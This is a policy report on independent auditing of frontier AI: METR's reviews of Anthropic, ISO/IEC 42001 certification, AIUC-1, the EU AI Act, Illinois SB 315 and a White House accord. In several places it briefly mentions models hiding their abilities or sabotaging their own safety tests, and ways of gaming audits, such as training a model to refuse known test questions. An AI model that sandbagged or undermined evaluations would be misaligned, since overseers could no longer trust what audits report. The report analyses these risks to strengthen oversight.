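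If Tarnfield were secretly training a second, more dangerous model, a level 1 auditor could only ask whether there were any other models and accept the answer. A level 2 auditor would check a sample of the computing records, but might miss the ones that would reveal the model. A level 3 auditor would try to account for all of the company's computing power. If Tarnfield's chips ran for 100m hours last quarter and its declared work explained 80m, the auditor would need to find out how the other 20m were used.

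But such accounting is technically difficult, and Tarnfield could falsify the logs. A level 4 auditor would therefore need chips that produce records the company cannot alter, and would have to check the chips for tampering. Related technology is still at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that lets an outsider test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

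The top two levels also need new institutions. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors, and an oversight body must be able to read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself. METR already turns down company money, but no such oversight body exists. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they stressed that both dates were uncertain.

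### The developers' view of outside assessment

AI developers have tended to describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that its member companies use third-party assessments to confirm that they did their own tests properly, to test their models by different methods, or to bring in expertise or staff they lack.

The last of these is useful but hardly a check. If Tarnfield has no biologists and hires some to design a test, they are helping it do its own safety work. Tarnfield could still call this a third-party assessment, although nobody has examined its claims.

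The Frontier Model Forum says each method has weaknesses. Repeating a company's tests can expose mistakes in how it ran them, but takes a lot of time and computing power. Reviewing a test's design can show that it measures textbook biology instead of the ability to make a weapon, but not that someone ran it incorrectly. Reviewing the whole safety argument shows how the safeguards are meant to work, but not how they work under stress. METR mostly used the second and third methods to criticize Anthropic's survey, which may be why its criticism could be so specific without much access.

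The main disagreement is over who decides when a company needs outside scrutiny. The Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal processes but do not replace them, and that developers may choose the timing and depth of assessments most likely to be informative. A model far from a dangerous threshold might need only a few targeted checks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope if they find something worrying, and judge the company as a whole. The positions differ partly because the Forum's report explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance.

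Evaluators are scarce, so there is a good case for matching their effort to the risk. But the Forum's approach relies on the company's own view of how close a model is to a threshold, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about this in autumn 2026. Anthropic had judged that its models were still short of the early warning threshold. If outsiders had been called in only after a model crossed it, METR might never have seen the evidence that made it doubt that judgment.

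### Whether dependence has softened the findings

Evaluators' dependence on the companies is well documented, partly because METR has been candid about it. In its report on the four-company pilot, METR said its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It offered them the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

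METR mentions leaving out weak and irrelevant claims as an effect of its relationships with the companies, which suggests that it might have kept some of them if it had not needed the companies' cooperation. However, any careful author leaves out such claims, whether or not they flatter anyone. METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes are marginal.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks financial auditors with similar ties might have to step aside.

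The strongest of these objections is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor over a harsh report. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Those terms deny Anthropic a veto over METR's risk analysis but do not oblige it to keep METR on.

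Social ties and dependence on access give METR reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been, and there is some evidence that it hasn't. METR published its view that Anthropic's reasoning in the February report was inadequate and pointed out the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic responded by giving it more access. METR then publicly disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. An evaluator concerned only with protecting its access would have had good reason to avoid both criticisms.

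Still, in those two reviews, and in the first one on sabotage, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, most likely because it was. But an evaluator risks less by criticizing a company's reasoning than by publicly saying that its models are too dangerous to use, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have not yet tested whether it would say so. Nobody has shown that METR or any other evaluator changed a conclusion to please a developer. This would be hard to show from outside, because the best evidence would be a comparison of METR's public report with its reports to the four companies, which remain confidential.

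## Which AI standards exist and who approves the auditors

METR didn't need approval from any outside body to review Anthropic's risk reports, and no outside body could disqualify it for doing the work badly. In many other industries, firms that issue safety or quality certificates hold an accreditation they can lose. Accreditors have recently begun to approve firms for AI work too, but only to judge how an organisation manages AI, not whether a frontier model is safe to release.

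### How a certificate gets its authority

A standards organisation publishes requirements, and a certification body audits companies against them. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another under an international agreement, so that a certificate issued in one country counts in others.

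BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. It has certified the way the accounting firm KPMG Australia manages AI (BSI, 2025) under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, published in late 2023. Three accreditation bodies have approved BSI to certify companies against this standard: the Dutch RvA, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the American ANAB, whose approval BSI (2026) announced in March. ANAB is a founding member of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over the international recognition agreements in January 2026, according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies AI professionals. No authority oversees that group, so the accreditors at the top rely on one another's honesty.

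BSI had certified KPMG Australia by July 2025, but UKAS did not accredit BSI for this work until November, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The certificate therefore seems to be older than BSI's British accreditation, though not necessarily its Dutch one. Firms can also sell certificates without any accreditation, so a careful reader looks for the accreditor's mark and checks when the accreditation began.

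Much of an accreditor's work is reading documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form from India's accreditation board on which a certification body lists the part of its manual that meets each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. Accreditors also watch some audits, but they can easily miss the bad ones. If a certifier carries out 200 audits a year and does ten of them badly, an accreditor that watches two at random has a 90% chance of seeing none of the ten. Auditors are also likely to take more care when someone is watching. Accreditation therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm's audits are good, and the firm that certified the Karachi factory before the fire was accredited.

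The company pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. A certifier that can choose among several accreditors could look for a lenient one. EU law reduces this risk by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body and barring these bodies from competing with one another.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose controls to deal with them. The company must also audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certifier checks that all this exists and works in practice. It visits twice before issuing the certificate, returns in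 each of the next two years, and repeats the full audit in the third.

A company can meet the standard and still have a dangerous model, because the standard lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Tarnfield could accept a 1% chance each year that someone will steal its weights, record its reasons and have a manager review the figure every quarter. The certifier could object to a skipped review but not to the 1% figure, because the standard sets no maximum risk.

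The rules for certifiers reflect this limit. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and the company may not imply that the certifier has approved a product. NABCB's form also states that a certification audit is not a check of legal compliance. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the American audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The certification is evidence about Anthropic's procedures but not about what its models can do, just as TÜV's approval of PIP's quality system was not evidence about the gel in PIP's implants.

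Certifiers also visit only once a year, and a company may release several models between visits. A certified company must promptly tell its certifier about changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a change of scope, but the rules do not list a new model among their examples.

The certificate could still make other audits easier. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list poor documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI and note that developers who move quickly between projects often treat documentation as optional. An auditor who wants to know why Tarnfield released a model needs a record of who approved it and on what evidence. But Verma and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company can become easier to audit without becoming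 safer, for instance by producing the documents auditors ask for.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, was the first international standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems. ISO describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB's form combines the two standards.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training and have recently done at least ten days of auditing or three full audits. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Team leaders normally need experience of ISO/IEC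 42001 audits, but information security audits can count instead during a transition of up to two years.

These requirements should keep out complete novices, but someone could meet all of them without having worked on a frontier model. The requirements would not ensure that an auditor could tell whether a model was hiding its abilities, or knew where copies of its weights were likely to be.

The rules on impartiality are stricter, and several would have helped in the cases of failed audits:

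- A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Andersen's consulting for Enron created this kind of conflict.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. If it has done so in the past, it should normally wait two years before certifying that client.
- It may not outsource the audit. In Karachi, the accredited certifier had used a subcontractor.
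- Before the audit, it must ask which records, source code or data the client will withhold as confidential. If it cannot do an adequate audit without them, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead.
- It must have insurance or a similar arrangement in proportion to its clients' revenue, to cover damage caused by its own failures in certification.

The access rule gives a certifier a formal reason to refuse a superficial audit, though a certifier that refuses may lose the fee. The insurance rule gives people harmed by a careless certifier a better chance of compensation. But the rule would also make certifying a company with billions of dollars in revenue expensive for a small specialist, which would favour large accounting firms.

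A certifier may still point out "opportunities for improvement", as long as it does not recommend a specific solution. This is reasonable, but Tarnfield's auditor could play down the 23 extra accounts by labelling them this way.

The client still chooses and pays the auditor. The certifier must show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but the client can replace it, and the section on impartiality doesn't limit how long a certifier may work with the same client. The auditors who invented pollution readings in Gujarat also held an official certification. Accreditors watch some audits, but their system includes none of the changes that led auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly.

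Outsiders also learn little from the audit. A certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but it must generally keep everything else confidential unless the client agrees to publish it. Readers of METR's published reviews of Anthropic can see where the company's reasoning was weak, while those who see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate learn only that the company passed.

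By late 2026, at least six certification bodies were accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Besides BSI and Schellman, they include DQS (2026), which ANAB accredited in February, and LRQA, which UKAS accredited. UKAS also accredited ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The American accounting firm Aprio received accreditation in July, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026). The total is probably much higher, since UKAS said in 2025 that seven bodies were close to accreditation and 12 more were applying.

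Many firms that offer to check AI are outside this system. When BSI published ISO/IEC 42006 in Britain, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them were also AI developers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it would benefit if customers avoided unaccredited providers.

### SOC 2 and a certificate for AI agents

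American companies that store other firms' data often rely on a different kind of report, called SOC 2. An accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as privacy and confidentiality. The report is an attestation, like PwC's reports on Facebook. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria, and state boards license the accountants who do the work.

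On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents. They called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from these systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Later that month the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*), so the SOC 2 part of the certification may change soon after the launch.

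AIUC-1 is closer to a product test than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it deals with how an agent behaves. But AIUC owns the standard, approves the auditors and issues the certificates, roles that the ISO system divides among different organisations. For example, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its agents had an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC issued the certificate, and Schellman, the first auditor AIUC had authorised, did the audit. KPMG describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents.

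The insurance could give AIUC a reason to be strict, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has covered causes damage. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories for the same reason. But if a policy pays at most $20m, the insurer loses no more from an accident that does $2bn of damage than from one that does $20m. An insurer may also ignore harm to people who can't easily sue its customer. So insurance gives an insurer more reason to prevent an agent from leaking a client's files than to prevent a catastrophe.

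Both partners gain from sales of the certification. More than 250 heads of security from large companies belong to the consortium behind AIUC-1. Their companies buy AI agents, so they have a good reason to want a demanding standard, but mainly for the risks to those companies. AICPA members can earn fees from the audits. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an AICPA manager argues that accountants are well placed to assess AI because they have the credibility and skills for assurance work. The article also points to their strict licensing. Accountants can lose their licenses for dishonesty, but licensing does not ensure that they understand AI.

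The main schemes differ in what the auditor examines and in who approves the auditor:

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who approves the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A national accreditation body |
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over customers' data | State boards that license accountants |
| AIUC-1 | The security, safety and reliability of an AI agent | AIUC |
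| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system, in the cases that need outside assessment | A national authority |

The audited company normally pays for the audit in all four. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess. By that definition, most of these would be second-party audits.

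### When the EU requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems but lets providers assess most of these systems themselves. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams checks its own product against the Act and signs a declaration that the product complies.

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, are the exception among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Their providers may assess themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or similar official specifications, and otherwise need a notified body. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the law's requirements. Better standards could therefore reduce the number of outside assessments by allowing providers of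 biometric systems to do their own.

For AI built into products such as medical devices, the procedure in the product's own law applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically mean that a notified body must examine the product. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's law allows it.

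The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late:

| High-risk AI | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities decide which organisations become notified bodies under the Act, and many of these authorities are new. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, Cyprus has made one commissioner responsible for both approving notified bodies and policing the market, while Finland has divided the work among existing agencies. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, September 2026) described member states as still building their enforcement systems.

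The July regulation includes two measures to speed up designation, though it doesn't state how many bodies have been designated. An organisation can apply for designation under the AI Act and certain product laws at the same time. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products take effect, so a body that wants to continue will need designation under the AI Act.

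Each designation will also specify the kinds of AI that a body may assess. One set of codes covers the product, another covers biometric uses and a third covers the underlying technology. A body that can test X-ray machines would not automatically qualify to assess facial recognition. An accreditor for frontier AI could likewise approve one organisation to test models' cyberattack skills and another to inspect the security of model weights.

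A separate part of the Act covers frontier models and does not require approval from a notified body. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models and many of the systems that a company builds on its own model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. The developer would therefore not choose the assessor, but only a limited range of systems need an outside assessment.

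### What frontier safety still lacks

The existing standards do not give frontier safety auditors a rule on how much risk is tolerable, tests that reliably measure that risk, an accreditor, or suitable qualifications for individuals.

Guidance for large aircraft allows each kind of catastrophic failure to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. Engineers can work towards this limit because they know how often individual parts fail and can calculate how often several will fail together. No standard sets an equivalent limit for frontier AI, so a company that calls its risk "very low" may mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

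A numerical limit on risk would not be enough for an audit. If regulators allowed a model at most a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, confirming this from experience alone with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, added up across all similar models. Auditors therefore need requirements they can check now, such as that a skilled team with a month and $500,000 cannot steal the model's weights. Someone would still have to justify the claim that passing this test makes the remaining risk tolerable.

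The second gap is in the tests. Verma and colleagues contrast AI with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools and metrics. A validated test of a dangerous ability would give similar results when different teams ran it, and its scores would predict what people could do with the model outside the test. That predictive value is especially hard to establish, because no one can ethically check whether a model with a high biology score would help people build a working weapon. There are also few models on which to check a test. If a test flagged all ten dangerous models in a trial, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such models in general, at the 95% confidence level.

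It is hard to accredit AI evaluators without agreed tests. National accreditors already approve laboratories under another international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and to estimate its margin of error. An AI evaluator could also apply once such methods existed. No accreditor yet approves evaluators against AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves. The US government could also license auditors directly, as some bills propose.

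Qualifications for individuals have advanced furthest. In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026), and TRECCERT has similar approval from ANAB. These certificates show that someone knows ISO/IEC 42001, but not that they could find a flaw in a company's argument that its model cannot sabotage its own safety tests.

A practical exam would be more informative. Examiners could hide ten weaknesses in a copy of a company's security system, or ten errors in a set of test results, and count how many a candidate found. It would cost more than a written exam, and the examiners would need new weaknesses or errors for each round. But it would measure something close to the work, whereas 24 hours of training and four years of IT experience only suggest that someone might be able to do it.

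### Whether to write the standards now

*Going pro?*, by Groves and her co-authors, draws on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, test models, write standards or train auditors. Interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience in managing risk. They supported standards because these would clarify what an audit covers and make the results more consistent. Without such standards, auditors working under New York's hiring law wrote their own criteria and calculated the same ratio in different ways.

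Some interviewees said that a standard can narrow an audit to what the standard mentions. Groves and colleagues conclude that accrediting or certifying auditors is no "silver bullet", partly because auditors with the same certificate may still work in very different ways. Interviewees disagreed about who should issue the credentials.

Formal standards take a long time to produce. ISO/IEC 42006 came out about 19 months after the standard its auditors were supposed to apply, and UKAS accredited its first certifier four months later. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but almost two years later the EU was still waiting for standards. During that time frontier developers replaced their models several times, so a detailed list of tests written at the start would probably have been out of date by the end.

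A published test is also easier to game. If Tarnfield knows auditors will ask its model the same 200 chemistry questions, it can train the model to refuse them without removing the underlying ability. Evaluators can keep some questions secret, as SecureBio does, but a standard usually has to be public so companies know what they must do. One solution is to publish which ability auditors will test and how they will score it, but change the questions each time.

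In 2024, David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising its methods. They feared that a growing number of inconsistent standards would do more harm than good. A board could respond faster than an international committee, but the companies and audit firms would have a strong interest in who sat on it. Frequent changes would also make it harder to compare this year's audit with last year's.

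*Going pro?* recommends combining general standards with narrower ones for particular systems and industries, and certifying auditors in separate specialisms. For frontier AI, the general standards could come first. Auditors already know enough to require a complete list of where model weights are stored, a dated copy of the evidence, and disclosure of who paid and what the company withheld. These rules should last through many generations of models. Limits on dangerous abilities will need more frequent revision, and the first versions will be partly guesswork.

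Starting with the general part is risky because companies may present it as the whole. A certificate for good record-keeping could help Tarnfield persuade customers, and perhaps legislators, that it needs no further checks. ISO/IEC 42006 deals with a similar problem by requiring a disclaimer about products on every certificate. A similar rule could require frontier safety certificates to state whether the auditor judged the risk from the company's models or only checked its procedures.

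## What new laws and the White House accord ask of AI auditors

Illinois and the White House have both called for outside auditors of frontier AI without waiting for a standard or an accreditor. The governor of Illinois signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary.

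| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500m a year | The six companies that signed |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The company; no rule on fees |
| Who qualifies | A firm with "demonstrated competence"; nobody has to approve it | An independent "auditor or evaluator", undefined |
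| Criteria | One section of the law, including the developer's own framework | Whether the company's internal controls work |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | No stated terms |
| Who sees the report | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad finding | The state may sue for up to $1m, or $3m for later violations | The board committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |
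| Timing | Every year from 2028 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The law is far more detailed, but neither text gives anyone outside the company a say in choosing the auditor.

### What an Illinois audit covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models need an audit only if they and their affiliates had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that had raised $5bn and trained an equally capable model would not need one if it had almost no sales.

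The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, and risks from models the developer uses internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

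The audit clause did not change between the engrossed text, which the Illinois General Assembly prepared for its first chamber to vote on, and the text it sent to the governor.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from disclosure to independent verification, but the developer still writes most of what the auditor verifies. The developer's framework has to describe its approach to each of the ten subjects, and the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Facebook's privacy order gave the company similar freedom, and its assessor approved the resulting 61 controls.

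The Act gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the Act. Tarnfield would be safer promising to "limit access" to its weights than promising that at most 40 named employees can read them. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the auditor found 63 accounts with access in March and Tarnfield raised the limit to 70 in April, Tarnfield would still have broken its rule in March, but the same 63 accounts would pass next year's audit.

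An Illinois auditor has two ways to go beyond checking compliance. The report must include a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, so an auditor could point out that a limit of 70 accounts is hard to defend. Section 10 also bans misleading statements, so if Tarnfield tells the public its weights are well protected and the auditor finds they are not, the auditor has grounds to report a violation. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

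Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the auditor doesn't have to check whether they did. Theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so Tarnfield would not necessarily have to tell the state if someone copied its weights. The yearly audit might be Illinois's first chance to learn of the theft. Facebook's 2019 settlement closed a similar gap with a duty to report incidents.

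From 1 January 2028, developers must have a framework and have it audited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the rest of the law starts a year earlier. Developers must "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first report on a full year of compliance will probably appear in 2029.

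### Who may carry out an Illinois audit

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase to mean the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover how to plan an audit and weigh evidence, but not how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. No equivalent exists for frontier safety, so audit firms will have to decide what the phrase requires until a court or the legislature does. An accounting firm could argue that this wording favours accountants, while an evaluator such as METR could point to "best practices" and to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

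The rule on competence is just as loose. A firm needs "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise" in frontier model safety. A large consultancy that had hired three specialists for an earlier project could claim to meet this. The Act doesn't specify how many such people must work on the audit, but the report must list everyone involved, which would let readers see how many were specialists.

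The Illinois Act doesn't require anyone to approve the choice of auditor. Under the 2012 order, the FTC could reject an assessor that Facebook proposed, but the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act, have no such power. They may not learn who the auditor was until the report arrives. The Act also doesn't require auditors to be accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 or any other standard.

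The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest" in the other, but it doesn't define the term. An audit firm that owned shares in Tarnfield would clearly be disqualified. Consulting is harder to judge. Andersen earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. A reading of "financial interest" strict enough to cover a contract like that could rule out the audit fee too, which the Act expressly allows. It is also unclear whether the Act would let a reseller audit its supplier. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise.

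The rule covers the audit firm but may not cover the people who work for it. The report must disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, so a reviewer who still held $3m of Tarnfield stock would have to be named as having a conflict but might still be allowed to work on the audit. The Act sets no waiting period for former employees and no limit on how many years the same firm can audit a company.

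Payment must not depend on the audit's results, which rules out the crudest bribes, such as a bonus for a clean report. But in the earlier fee example, the auditor's incentive came from the $10m it expected to earn over the next five years, and Tarnfield can still give that work to someone else.

### What the auditor, the state and the public can see

The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This improves on voluntary evaluations, in which the company can refuse or withdraw access. But the word "materials" fits documents better than live systems, and the access clause doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing a model. An auditor could reasonably insist on seeing Tarnfield's permission system, since the limit on accounts cannot be checked without it. The Act provides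 no procedure for settling the dispute if Tarnfield offers an exported list instead. The auditor could still describe the refusal in the report, which must explain what information the auditor reviewed.

Developers may impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring it to work on the company's premises or forbidding it to take notes, make copies or remove anything. These rules could prevent a leak, but they are hard to reconcile with the accounting standards that the Act seems to invoke, which require auditors to document their evidence. Suppose a second team later wanted to check the count of 63 accounts. If the first team couldn't keep a copy of the list, and Tarnfield had since deleted 23 of the accounts, the second team would have no complete list to check the count against.

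When the work is finished, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The Act defines neither phrase. An auditor could decide that 63 accounts instead of 40 is a material deviation, or that Tarnfield substantially complied because it had a limit, reviewed it and was already removing old accounts. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. British and Dutch studies differ on whether requiring a signature improves financial audits.

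The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. These officials can also ask for access to the report, but that clause also refers to a version "with redactions". Ordinarily, then, only the auditor and the company may read the whole report. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

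The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. In Illinois the company writes this explanation, whereas METR wrote something similar when Anthropic redacted its report, and could also disclose whether the redactions affected METR's conclusions. A finding that former staff can still read the weights would embarrass Tarnfield, but it is also a security weakness, so the company could honestly argue for redacting it.

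The Act also does not require an auditor to warn anyone outside the company about an urgent danger. Its whistleblower rules appear to protect only the developer's own employees who deal with critical safety risks. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would need to rely on other laws for protection.

### What a bad finding costs in Illinois

A bad report has no automatic effect, such as delaying a model's release or suspending a certificate. But a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, so a report that described 23 unauthorised accounts would give the attorney general the outline of a case. The penalty can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. Only the attorney general, not the people harmed, can sue under the Act.

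The maximum fine for a first violation, $1m, is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company just over the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with sales of $50bn. Suppose Tarnfield needed three weeks to repair a weakness that the auditor had found, and each day's delay to its next model cost $5m. The delay would cost $105m, about a hundred times the maximum fine. A developer that skips its audit altogether faces the same maximum, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated an audit at the second of their four levels of assurance would cost.

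Publicity will probably matter more to most companies than the fine. Large customers may ask for the report before signing a contract, and few frontier developers would want to be the only one without an audit. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can see whose reports to expect.

A clean report also helps the company. Under the exemption for good-faith statements, Tarnfield could defend a false claim about its security by showing that an independent auditor had agreed with it. FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen made a similar argument in the data security case mentioned earlier.

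The Act penalises developers but sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for its audits of PIP, but under general law and after many years. An Illinois auditor could face a negligence suit or, if it is an accounting firm, lose its licence, though neither depends on this Act.

Developers may eventually be able to satisfy Illinois by obeying a federal rule instead. The emergency agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if it requires incident reports and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Those federal audits must cover incident reporting, which Illinois doesn't require of its own audits. The White House accord probably won't qualify because it doesn't require companies to do anything.

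### The White House accord

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls for four layers of oversight:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
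- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The structure resembles the one that large companies use to audit their finances. It has an advantage over Illinois's law because the auditor reports to directors, who can delay a model or dismiss an executive. Directors may not use these powers, since Enron's board had an audit committee that failed to prevent the company's accounting fraud.

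Nobody outside the company has to receive the report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was to give the American people and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He described boards reviewing the auditors' reports, but customers will find it hard to gain much confidence from a report they cannot read. He also called the accord a start.

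President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it states that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. A company that falsely told customers it was complying might still be accused of deceiving them, and the FTC's case against Facebook began with an accusation of that kind.

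The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan sets out:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
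| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Under this timetable, auditors start a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are due. Hiring early makes sense if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. But a company with four weeks to write its minimum standards will be tempted to ask the newly hired auditors for help. The auditor would then be checking controls it had helped to design, as Andersen did at Enron.

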